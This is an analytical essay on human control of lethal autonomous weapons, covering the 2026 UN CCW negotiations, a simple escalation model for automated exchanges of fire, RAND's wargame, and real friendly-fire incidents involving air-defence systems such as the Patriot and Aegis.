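The Chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep the specific measures in the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control. It also defended the draft's requirements that the weapons' functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, arguing that these are essential to making human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch (2026), in comments on the draft, supported two other safeguards, which were ensuring that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters and providing a way to deactivate or neutralise the system. It also wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control.

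During the final session, the wording changed to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Peru's and Chile's remarks in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that the draft of 3 September still included predictability, reliability and traceability.

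Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted two days later contains none of these requirements. It also drops earlier references to design, development and ethical considerations, and covers only international humanitarian law instead of international law in general. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The group adopted it by consensus, officially on 4 September.

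According to another United Nations transcript, the Chair also explained which weapons the text covers. Coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group considered proposals to define LAWS by their purpose or primary function but did not adopt them, so being defensive does not by itself exempt a weapon. The text excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people have chosen only a category, and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as LAWS.

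This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Under both, one decision can cover a whole group of targets. The provisions on LAWS would not apply to such an attack. Governments disagreed about how to word this exclusion. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to mentioning the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that choice.

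Governments also disagreed about how much the agreed text obliges them to do. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the provision on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions that a human has authorised beforehand, including self-protection. Self-protection matters for flash wars because a drone that shoots back to protect itself is reacting to the other side's fire without waiting for a human.

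Governments showed similar differences the following week, when they met to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Britain and China welcomed the report and wanted further work within the CCW, without asking for a treaty.

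### The outcome in November

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the parties but short of the consensus they needed. Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed to start negotiating. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

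The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise in which governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Over the next two years, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the result and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

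No treaty explicitly requires human control over autonomous weapons. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but states disagree about how much human control it already requires.

### Three readings and one gun

The accounts differ mainly in when a person must act, which gives three readings of the standard. The **strict** reading requires a person to approve each engagement. The **supervisory** reading allows the weapon to engage on its own, but a person must be able to halt it. The **bounded** reading allows the weapon to act unattended within limits on targets, area and duration that people set beforehand.

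| Account | Closest reading | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Robot Arms Control | Strict | Active human part in every attack, with time to deliberate |
| Article 36 (2016) | Bounded, with a supervisory element | Human judgement on each attack, plus potential for timely intervention |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Bounded | Informed decision to use the weapon, with no need to be able to recall it |
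| SIPRI–ICRC report | Bounded and supervisory | The mix depends on the setting |
| Directive 3000.09 | Bounded | Limits on time and area; supervision can exempt a defensive weapon from senior review |
| Geneva text, December 2025 | Bounded | Limits on targets, time, area and engagements; self-destruction can replace a human halt |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not fit in the table because a weapon could meet or fail their conditions under any of the readings. The strict reading requires more than the committee's wording does if one attack contains several engagements.

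The Phalanx gun shows what the readings mean in practice. In automatic mode, its radar detects an approaching object, its computer calculates from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. In manual mode, the system recommends firing, but an operator must press a button before the gun fires. Suppose a destroyer carries a Phalanx through a narrow strait during a crisis.

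The strict reading requires the crew to keep the gun in manual mode for the whole passage. This increases the risk that several missiles arriving together will get through, which is the kind of attack the automatic mode is meant to stop. The supervisory reading allows the automatic mode as long as a trained operator sits at the console, can see what the gun is about to engage, and can order it to hold fire. The ship no longer complies if the operator leaves or if the display shows a target only after the gun has fired at it. The bounded reading allows the captain to check the air traffic, set which directions and kinds of object the gun responds to, and switch it on for the two hours of the passage without anyone having to watch it.

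Suppose a friendly helicopter approaches quickly on a threatening course. Under the strict reading, the gun fires only if someone mistakenly approves the shot. Under the supervisory reading, it fires unless someone notices and objects in time. Under the bounded reading, the helicopter's safety depends on whether the captain foresaw such a flight. People who say a human can always stop the weapon assume at least the supervisory reading, but the December 2025 text and the American directive, with few exceptions, permit the bounded one.

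The strict reading guarantees the first part of the claim under test, that no engagement starts without a human decision. The supervisory reading requires a way to halt a wrong engagement, but how often operators would use it is an empirical question. A bounded weapon offers neither protection once it is running, although its limits cap how far and how long it can go wrong.

### Why escalation falls outside the standard

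All three readings concern one side's use of its own weapons. The usual unit of analysis is the attack, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. It doesn't normally require them to consider whether the adversary will shoot back or whether the exchange will then grow.

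A lawful, well-controlled engagement can therefore still escalate a conflict. Suppose the destroyer's crew correctly identifies an unarmed military surveillance drone from the country on the far shore and approves shooting it down under their rules of engagement. That country has set a coastal battery to fire on any ship that destroys one of its aircraft, and an officer there approves the launch. Both sides have satisfied even the strict reading, and no civilian has been harmed, but the battery has now fired missiles at the destroyer.

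Some proposals to tighten the rules would still allow such exchanges. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would protect civilians, because these objects are much less likely than a bus or a building to turn out to be civilian. But two automated forces in a flash war would mostly be shooting at these same objects.

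The December 2025 text does not mention escalation or interaction with an adversary's systems. Its closest phrase is "unintended engagements", which does not cover an intended shot that provokes an unforeseen reply. Neither subject appears in the Chair's summary of the elements adopted in September or in Human Rights Watch's account of what the negotiators cut.

Governments and international bodies have noticed the danger. In the preamble to its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, the General Assembly expressed concern that they could lower the threshold for conflict. The ICRC warned of "dangers of conflict escalation" in its 2021 position on the weapons, and Austria told the September 2026 meeting that their effect on peace and security made regulation urgent. All three gave these risks as reasons for having rules, but none made escalation part of the test for whether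 a person is in control.

A cap on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously, one of the measures in the December 2025 text, might still slow a flash war, although its purpose is to keep the weapon's effects within the law. The cap would force the weapon to stop after, say, four shots, however many the other side had fired. Each government would choose its own number, and the text does not require it to tell its adversary the number.

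## How much can happen before a supervisor steps in?

A cap of four shots is useful because people take time to react, so a supervisor can't always stop a faulty weapon after one shot. We can estimate how much a weapon could do before the supervisor stops it. The firing rates, delays and magazine sizes in the calculations below are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

### One faulty weapon

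Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, it depends on how hazardous each shot is (a 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser), how fast the weapon fires, how long the correction takes, how many rounds the weapon carries and how far it can reach.

Suppose a weapon starts firing at the wrong things and continues until somebody stops it. Let *r* be its firing rate, *L* the time from the first wrong shot until the weapon stops, and *M* the number of rounds in its magazine. Then:

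wrong shots = min(*M*, *r* × *L*)

A battery that carries 16 missiles and fires one every 5 seconds will fire 4 wrong shots if its crew needs 20 seconds to stop it, and 12 if the crew needs a minute. The launcher is empty after 80 seconds, so a supervisor who takes longer prevents none of the shots.

L is the time a supervisor needs to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act. Pressing a switch takes a second or two, so most of L is probably spent understanding the problem. Scharre gives two civilian examples of how long this can take. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 worked out within 11 seconds of the autopilot disengaging that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misread what the aircraft was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems and the operators had reacted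 within 13 seconds of the first fault. But it took the operators eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, because a repair tag covered its indicator light. The battery in the example could have emptied its launcher six times in those eight minutes. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open.

A weapon's supervisor should usually be faster than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the supervisor can switch the weapon off without knowing what is wrong with it. A reactor stays hot after it shuts down, so its operators had to find the fault. But switching off a weapon on suspicion does little harm only when nobody is attacking. Halting a working battery during a real missile attack may get the crew killed, and a supervisor who knows this will want to be fairly sure something is wrong first.

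A faulty weapon with a longer reach is more likely to come across a wrong target. HARM, a missile whose operator picks a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, which searches an area for radars, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but a Harpy with the same recognition fault would have over 30 times as long to come across a friendly or civilian radar. An operator who discovers the fault can stop launching Harpys but may be unable to recall those already flying. The formula counts launches, so it understates how long the danger lasts after launches stop.

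Scharre also imagines a radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles, stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours and needs no approval to fire. It could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Because it can return to base, commanders could send it on patrol before any fighting had begun, potentially leaving the decision to start fighting to the drone.

### The same fault in many weapons

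Copies of a weapon share its software faults. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the planes. Testing had not revealed the problem.

More testing reduces faults but does not eliminate them. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can bring software down to between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at those rates would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most are presumably harmless, but nobody can check every combination of circumstances to find the ones that are not.

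If ten linked batteries have the same fault and every crew takes 20 seconds to react, they fire 40 wrong shots, or 4 each. Crews will differ, though. If one crew stops its battery after 20 seconds and the other nine take a minute, the total is 4 + 9 × 12, or 112. If the fastest crew can send a halt order that stops the other batteries 5 seconds later, the total falls to 4 + 9 × 5, or 49. A network that spreads a fault can therefore also help crews stop it. But an enemy who learned to send that order could disarm all ten batteries at once.

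A fault also needs a trigger. An odd radar reflection might trigger it only in the battery that detects the reflection, while an error in a shared radar picture could trigger it in every battery at once. Linking the batteries therefore makes simultaneous failure more likely, even if each one is as reliable as before.

### What approving each shot changes

With a person in the loop, the number of wrong shots depends on the crew's judgement, not its reaction time. A crew that rejects the first mistaken target fires no wrong shots. Suppose the crew wrongly approves each mistaken target with probability *p* and switches the battery off the first time it refuses one. The expected number of wrong shots is then *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … + *p*¹⁶, which is about 1 if *p* is 0.5 and about 7 if *p* is 0.9.

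So approval works much better than supervision if the crew can tell good targets from bad, but loses much of its advantage if they can't. The calculation also treats each decision as independent. A crew who believe from their display that they are under attack would probably approve the next shot for the same reason as the last, as some air-defence crews have done.

Approval also slows the battery down. Firing every 5 seconds, it can shoot at eight incoming missiles in 40 seconds, but only four if each approval takes 10 seconds.

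A ship's crew has more time to respond if they detect a missile earlier. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile that skims the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile would then arrive in 110 seconds at 900 kilometres an hour, or in 40 seconds at 2,500 kilometres an hour. These calculated times assume that the radar detects the missile at once and that no aircraft has seen it earlier.

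A gun that opens fire only in the last 2 kilometres has 8 seconds against the slower missile and 3 against the faster one. With L at 20 seconds, its supervisor could not halt a wrong engagement before it was over. The crew's control would consist mainly of what they do before the gun fires, when they could identify the object while it is further away or set the gun to ignore certain directions.

### When the other side shoots back

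If a battery shoots at its own side's aircraft by mistake, the harm stops growing when the battery stops firing. But if it hits a rival's ship, the rival may shoot back, and what happens next depends on both sides.

A simple model needs two quantities. *R* is the average number of return shots that each shot provokes, and *d* is the delay before they come. (Epidemiologists use R in a similar way, for the number of people each patient infects.) The first shot draws R shots after d seconds, those draw R² shots after another d seconds, and so on. If people halt the exchange at time L, the total number of shots by then is:

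1 + R + R² + … + R^(L/d)

| Return shots per shot (R) | Delay (d) | Shots after 30 seconds | Shots after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 seconds | 32 | over 6 million |
| 0.8 | 5 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 30 seconds | 2.5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 30 seconds | 1.8 | 4 |

The figure of six million missiles in three minutes assumes unlimited ammunition and an R that stays at 1.5. No armed force has that many missiles. If each side had one launcher with 16 missiles, the side that fired first would run out after about 30 seconds.

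Suppose requiring approval lengthens the delay from 5 seconds to 30. With R at 1.5, the total after half a minute falls from 32 shots to 2.5, but the exchange still reaches 32 shots after three minutes. Supervision that only slows the replies gives commanders and governments more time to act, but if they do nothing, the exchange grows just as far. The growth ends only if R falls below 1.

People can lower R by refusing to shoot back. To bring it below 1, both sides have to refuse more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of the replies their systems propose, which is a third when R is 1.5 and two-thirds when R is 3.

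A supervisor whose job is to catch mistakes might refuse far fewer replies than that. Suppose one reply in ten is a mistake, such as a shot at the wrong ship, and supervisors on both sides stop every mistake. R falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the exchange still reaches about 20 shots in 30 seconds. All 20 would be correct under the rules of the side that fired them. To stop the growth, someone would also have to refuse replies that the rules permit, which is a different job from checking the machine's target.

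### Can one side end it alone?

The two sides may respond at different rates. If A fires *a* shots for each one it receives and B fires *b*, each of A's shots leads to *a* × *b* more by A one round later. The exchange grows only if this product is above 1. The price of the insect book grew because the booksellers' two multipliers also had a product above 1. If B fires 1.5 shots for each one it receives, A can stop the growth on its own by firing fewer than two shots for every three it receives.

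This result is more encouraging than Brown, Gould and Hamilton's view that something must halt escalation on all sides at once. But restraint puts the side that shows it at a disadvantage. If A fires the first shot and then returns half a shot for each one it receives, while B returns 1.5, A fires 4 shots in total and receives 6.

The result also depends on B firing only in reply. If B's systems are set to keep attacking once fighting starts, or B's commander sees A's silence as an opportunity, then A's halt stops only A's own fire. The outcome therefore depends less on how fast B reacts than on whether its weapons are set only to return fire, which A may not know.

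### What the model leaves out

R depends on what automated systems shoot at. A gun that shoots down an incoming missile doesn't hit the other side's forces, so it gives the other side little reason to fire again. Two ships armed only with Phalanx, on opposite sides of a strait, could not fight a flash war. The supervised defences that many countries have today mostly shoot at incoming weapons, so their R may be close to zero. R can exceed 1 only when automated systems also fire at launchers, ships, aircraft or drones.

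R would also change during a real exchange. A damaged ship may be unable to reply, and others may join in. The delay varies too, and commanders can decide to attack or stop for reasons unrelated to the last shot.

R is only an average, so chance also matters. If the number of replies to each shot varies randomly around 1.5 (a Poisson distribution), about four in ten exchanges die out on their own, usually after a few shots. Two navies could therefore go through several short incidents and wrongly conclude that their automatic rules were safe.

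No public study appears to have measured R for two real forces, and armed forces have good reasons to keep their rules for returning fire secret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares feedback loops between opposing autonomous weapons to flash crashes, which makes the danger plausible but does not quantify it. Language models playing national leaders escalated in simulations summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but those simulations tested policy choices, not the speed of opposing weapons. Most of the evidence about how people would set up such weapons in a crisis comes from wargames.

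### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, used a wargame to study what happens to a crisis when both sides have autonomous weapons. In the scenario, as Wong described it in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast.

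In this game, players chose "full auto" to show resolve, and their systems then used force that nobody intended. According to RAND, the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

In the model's terms, a player who chose full auto shortened the delay and gave up the chance to refuse a reply. Players did this on purpose, to signal that they had given up control. If commanders behave the same way in a real crisis, they will remove human approval when it could do the most good. A rule that requires approval only in normal conditions would not help much.

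The best argument for sending the signal is that it could also prevent a fight. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023), an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, considers a naval blockade whose weapons fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. He argues that the blockade is most stable if the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows it, because everyone then understands where the line is and what happens to a ship that crosses it. If the weapons are unpredictable but the other side believes they are reliable, the blockade is a bluff. If they are reliable but the signal fails to convey this, the other side has to guess. If the weapons are unpredictable and the signal fails, neither side knows what will happen when a ship crosses the line.

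The stable case is hard to achieve because outsiders cannot see the weapon's setting. Sauer points out that inspecting a weapon from the outside does not reveal how much it depends on human input, so others may not believe a navy that announces it has switched to automatic. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals people send back, especially attempts to de-escalate. The software may not distinguish a ship that slows down to show it wants no trouble from any other ship inside the set distance.

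The fighting in the game grew until people died, although the researchers had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This suggests that R could be low while only machines are lost and then jump when someone is killed, which the model's constant R can't capture. Uncrewed weapons may also make governments readier to start fighting. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with such weapons makes it politically easier to wage war.

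RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game can't show how likely a flash war is. In most wargames the designers or umpires decide how the machines behave, so any surprise partly reflects their assumptions. The players risked nothing by choosing full auto, but a real commander would risk a crew. Testing whether autonomy caused the escalation would take many runs of the same crisis, some with automatic fire and some without. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for more games of this kind, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical analysis.

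Wong herself makes a more modest case for wargames. She cites Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on games at RAND, who said that even clever people can't list things that haven't occurred to them. The 2020 game revealed one such possibility, that players may use the autonomy setting to bargain. I think this is the game's most useful result, and it depends less than the escalation does on how the umpires programmed the machines.

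Other evidence is mixed. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, two analysts judged in 2018 that the effect of automated platforms on escalation was unclear. In a later report, also described by The Forge, the Center for Naval Analyses expected automated systems to be escalatory but relied largely on concepts rather than empirical cases. A later tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution put large uncrewed fleets on both sides of a crisis in the South China Sea. The game was designed to test rules of conduct for those fleets, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), so it provides little evidence of how fast an exchange would grow. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China did not, which fits the idea that restraint by one side can be worthwhile.

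### An encounter at sea

A Hoover Institution briefing for players of another crisis game (2023) describes how a naval encounter might begin. Chinese coast guard ships order an American carrier group to leave an area near the Taiwan Strait. Militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships, and Chinese fighters fly overhead, locking missile systems onto the ships and then unlocking them.

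In a similar hypothetical standoff between countries A and B, country A has a destroyer with an armed, uncrewed boat 15 kilometres ahead of it. Country B has a frigate 15 kilometres beyond the boat and an unarmed surveillance drone in the air. Both sides' weapons can automatically fire at anything that attacks their side's forces. Each side has a trained supervisor with a working stop switch. Missiles fly at 900 kilometres an hour, each system returns fire after 5 seconds, and A's supervisor needs 20 seconds to recognise a mistake.

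| Time | What happens | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | After B's fighters lock onto A's ships, both commanders switch to automatic fire | Either commander, by keeping approval of each shot |
| 10 minutes before | B's drone flies towards A's boat | B's drone operator, by turning back; A's captain, by telling the boat to hold fire |
| 0 seconds | The boat's software classifies the drone as an attacker, and the boat shoots it down | A's supervisor, if the display announces the shot early enough |
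| 5 seconds | B's frigate fires one missile at the boat | B's supervisor |
| 10 seconds | A's destroyer fires two missiles at the frigate | A's supervisor |
| 15 seconds | B's frigate fires three missiles at the destroyer | B's supervisor |
| 20 seconds | A's supervisor realises that the drone was unarmed and stops A's missile fire | Both commanders, by contacting each other |
| 65 seconds | The first missile reaches the boat | Before this, B's crew, if the missile accepts an abort command |
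| 130–135 seconds | The other five missiles reach the two ships | Before this, both crews, if their missiles accept an abort command |

A's supervisor reacts as fast as anyone could reasonably ask, but by then the two sides have fired seven shots, six of which are missiles still in the air. Halting A's fire prevents the next round but doesn't stop those six. B's crew can't see that A has stopped, only that two missiles are coming towards them.

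It is easiest to intervene before the first shot. The commanders have a whole day to decide whether to use automatic fire, and B would lose only a few photographs by turning the drone back. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expected senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons if China blockaded Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation. RAND's players instead gave weapons more autonomy when they wanted to look resolute. Real commanders could do either, and their choice probably matters more than how quickly their supervisors can intervene.

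After the first shot, B's supervisor has a harder decision than A's. The boat really has attacked B's drone, so the frigate's system has identified the right target and is following its rules. The only reason to veto the shot is that the loss of a drone may not justify firing a missile. A supervisor is unlikely to make that policy judgement in 5 seconds unless a commander has told them beforehand not to retaliate for a lost drone.

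Nobody has died yet, because the drone and the boat have no crews. The five missiles heading for the ships take two minutes to arrive, and the ships' defences may shoot them down. If the missiles accept an abort command, the commanders have nearly two minutes after A's halt to agree to use it. Otherwise, they can only warn each other and wait.

Now suppose that both sides require approval and each decision takes 30 seconds. A's operator wrongly approves the shot at the drone, and A's crew discovers the mistake 20 seconds later. B's officer has not yet decided how to respond, so A has 10 seconds to radio that the shot was an error. B's officer may not believe the message but can take it into account. In the automatic version, the two sides had fired three rounds of replies before A discovered its mistake. Approval can lower R as well as slow the exchange when the delay before a reply is longer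 than the time needed to discover an error.

The extra time helps much less if A's captain meant to destroy the drone but misjudged how B would take it. A's crew then has nothing to retract, and B's officer has the same reason to fire after 30 seconds as after 5.

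## Do supervisors catch errors in practice?

In the imagined encounter at sea, A's supervisor recognised the mistake after 20 seconds. Crews in real shootdowns have often taken longer, and some learned what they had hit only after the aircraft came down. Investigators have reconstructed several of these cases in enough detail to show what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and who decided to fire. Most involve air defences, the automated weapons that have seen the most combat. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how people operate these systems, treats the airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020 and the American Patriot errors of 2003 as problems of human–machine interaction.

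### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its scheduled route to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that airliners shared with military jets. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links the radar to the missiles, tracked the plane correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed. But several crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

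The crew had also linked the aircraft to a transponder code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and was picked up because a sailor had left his equipment pointed at the airport. The Airbus did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. He authorised the launch himself, and the ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on the Airbus.

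Scharre calls the requirement for a person to authorise each engagement a "natural fail-safe". The USS Vincennes had that fail-safe, but the person's understanding of the situation was worse than the machine's. This was partly because the display gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gunfight.

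### The Patriot errors of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery's system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators accepted the classification and shot down the jet, killing both airmen. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself against such a missile, so the shot was permissible given what the operators believed.

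Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot crew had queried the Tornado's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers by radio with a friendly code, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but did little to prepare them for false alarms.

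The next error came in April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

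There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Its onboard seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He doubted the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

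MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, apparently mistaking it for an enemy radar. The two weapons came into conflict even though their operators shared a commander and had every reason to avoid it.

### Trust and training

Hawley thinks the Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do and were not careless. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything else would be flying. Patriot works at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft, so its software has to deal with many more ambiguous objects. The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence a decision short of taking over.

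The Army nevertheless came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent, staffed the batteries with less experienced crews and trained them less. He had warned about this kind of reliance in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator who read the paper after the 2003 shootdowns told him it had predicted everything that happened.

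Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane also worried about crews' failure to take in what their screens showed and their "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley thinks people cannot stay vigilant in these conditions. He writes that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

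Official terms can make human control sound stronger than it is. Hawley says American air defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that developers treated it as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override an automatic shot is on the loop rather than in it.

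### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a crew near Tehran used a Tor, a Russian-made short-range air defence system, to shoot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting a reply.

Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had failed to realign the unit's radar with north after moving it. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran appeared to be flying towards the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required clearance less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about half a minute later.

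This account comes from a government investigating its own armed forces, and in 2021 a Canadian forensic team criticised it as incomplete and misleading. If it is right, someone failed to align the radar, the resulting error made the system display a believable target, and someone, perhaps in the same crew, decided to launch. The operator had half a minute to reconsider before the second missile, but nothing on his screen would have given him a reason to.

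### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case happened in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation. At 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, the cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were coming back to land. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected just in time. The other missed the second jet by one or two plane-lengths. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

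The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF had been failing for weeks, but that the people on watch did not know it was down that night. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

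So the crew of Gettysburg lacked information that the crew of Vincennes had. A working IFF system would have labelled the jets as friendly. The Navy found that the IFF software fault also affected other ships, and it told reporters it had since spent over $55 million correcting the Aegis system. The investigators still held the captain responsible, writing that the decision to shoot was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. He had approved the shots, and he could have known that his equipment was unreliable.

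The investigation also found that at 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a track previously marked as an enemy missile now appeared as friendly. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. In five minutes, the 16-missile battery in the earlier calculation could have emptied its launcher more than three times.

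### The Gulf in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put air defences under much heavier pressure. Its worst known friendly-fire incident may not have involved a supervised weapon. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that all six crew survived. A day later, people familiar with the matter pointed to at least one piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

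A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that he found the incident perplexing. A pilot should query the other aircraft's IFF and, if it gives no friendly reply, fly close enough to look. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The American military does not appear to have published its findings. If the early reports are right, the case is a useful comparison for the Patriot errors because it shows that people aiming a weapon themselves also misidentify friendly aircraft, and can do so several times in a row.

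The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. An Army investigation later found that the drone had evaded the defences, according to an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). A crew that has just seen what a missed drone can do will probably fire more readily at the next unidentified object.

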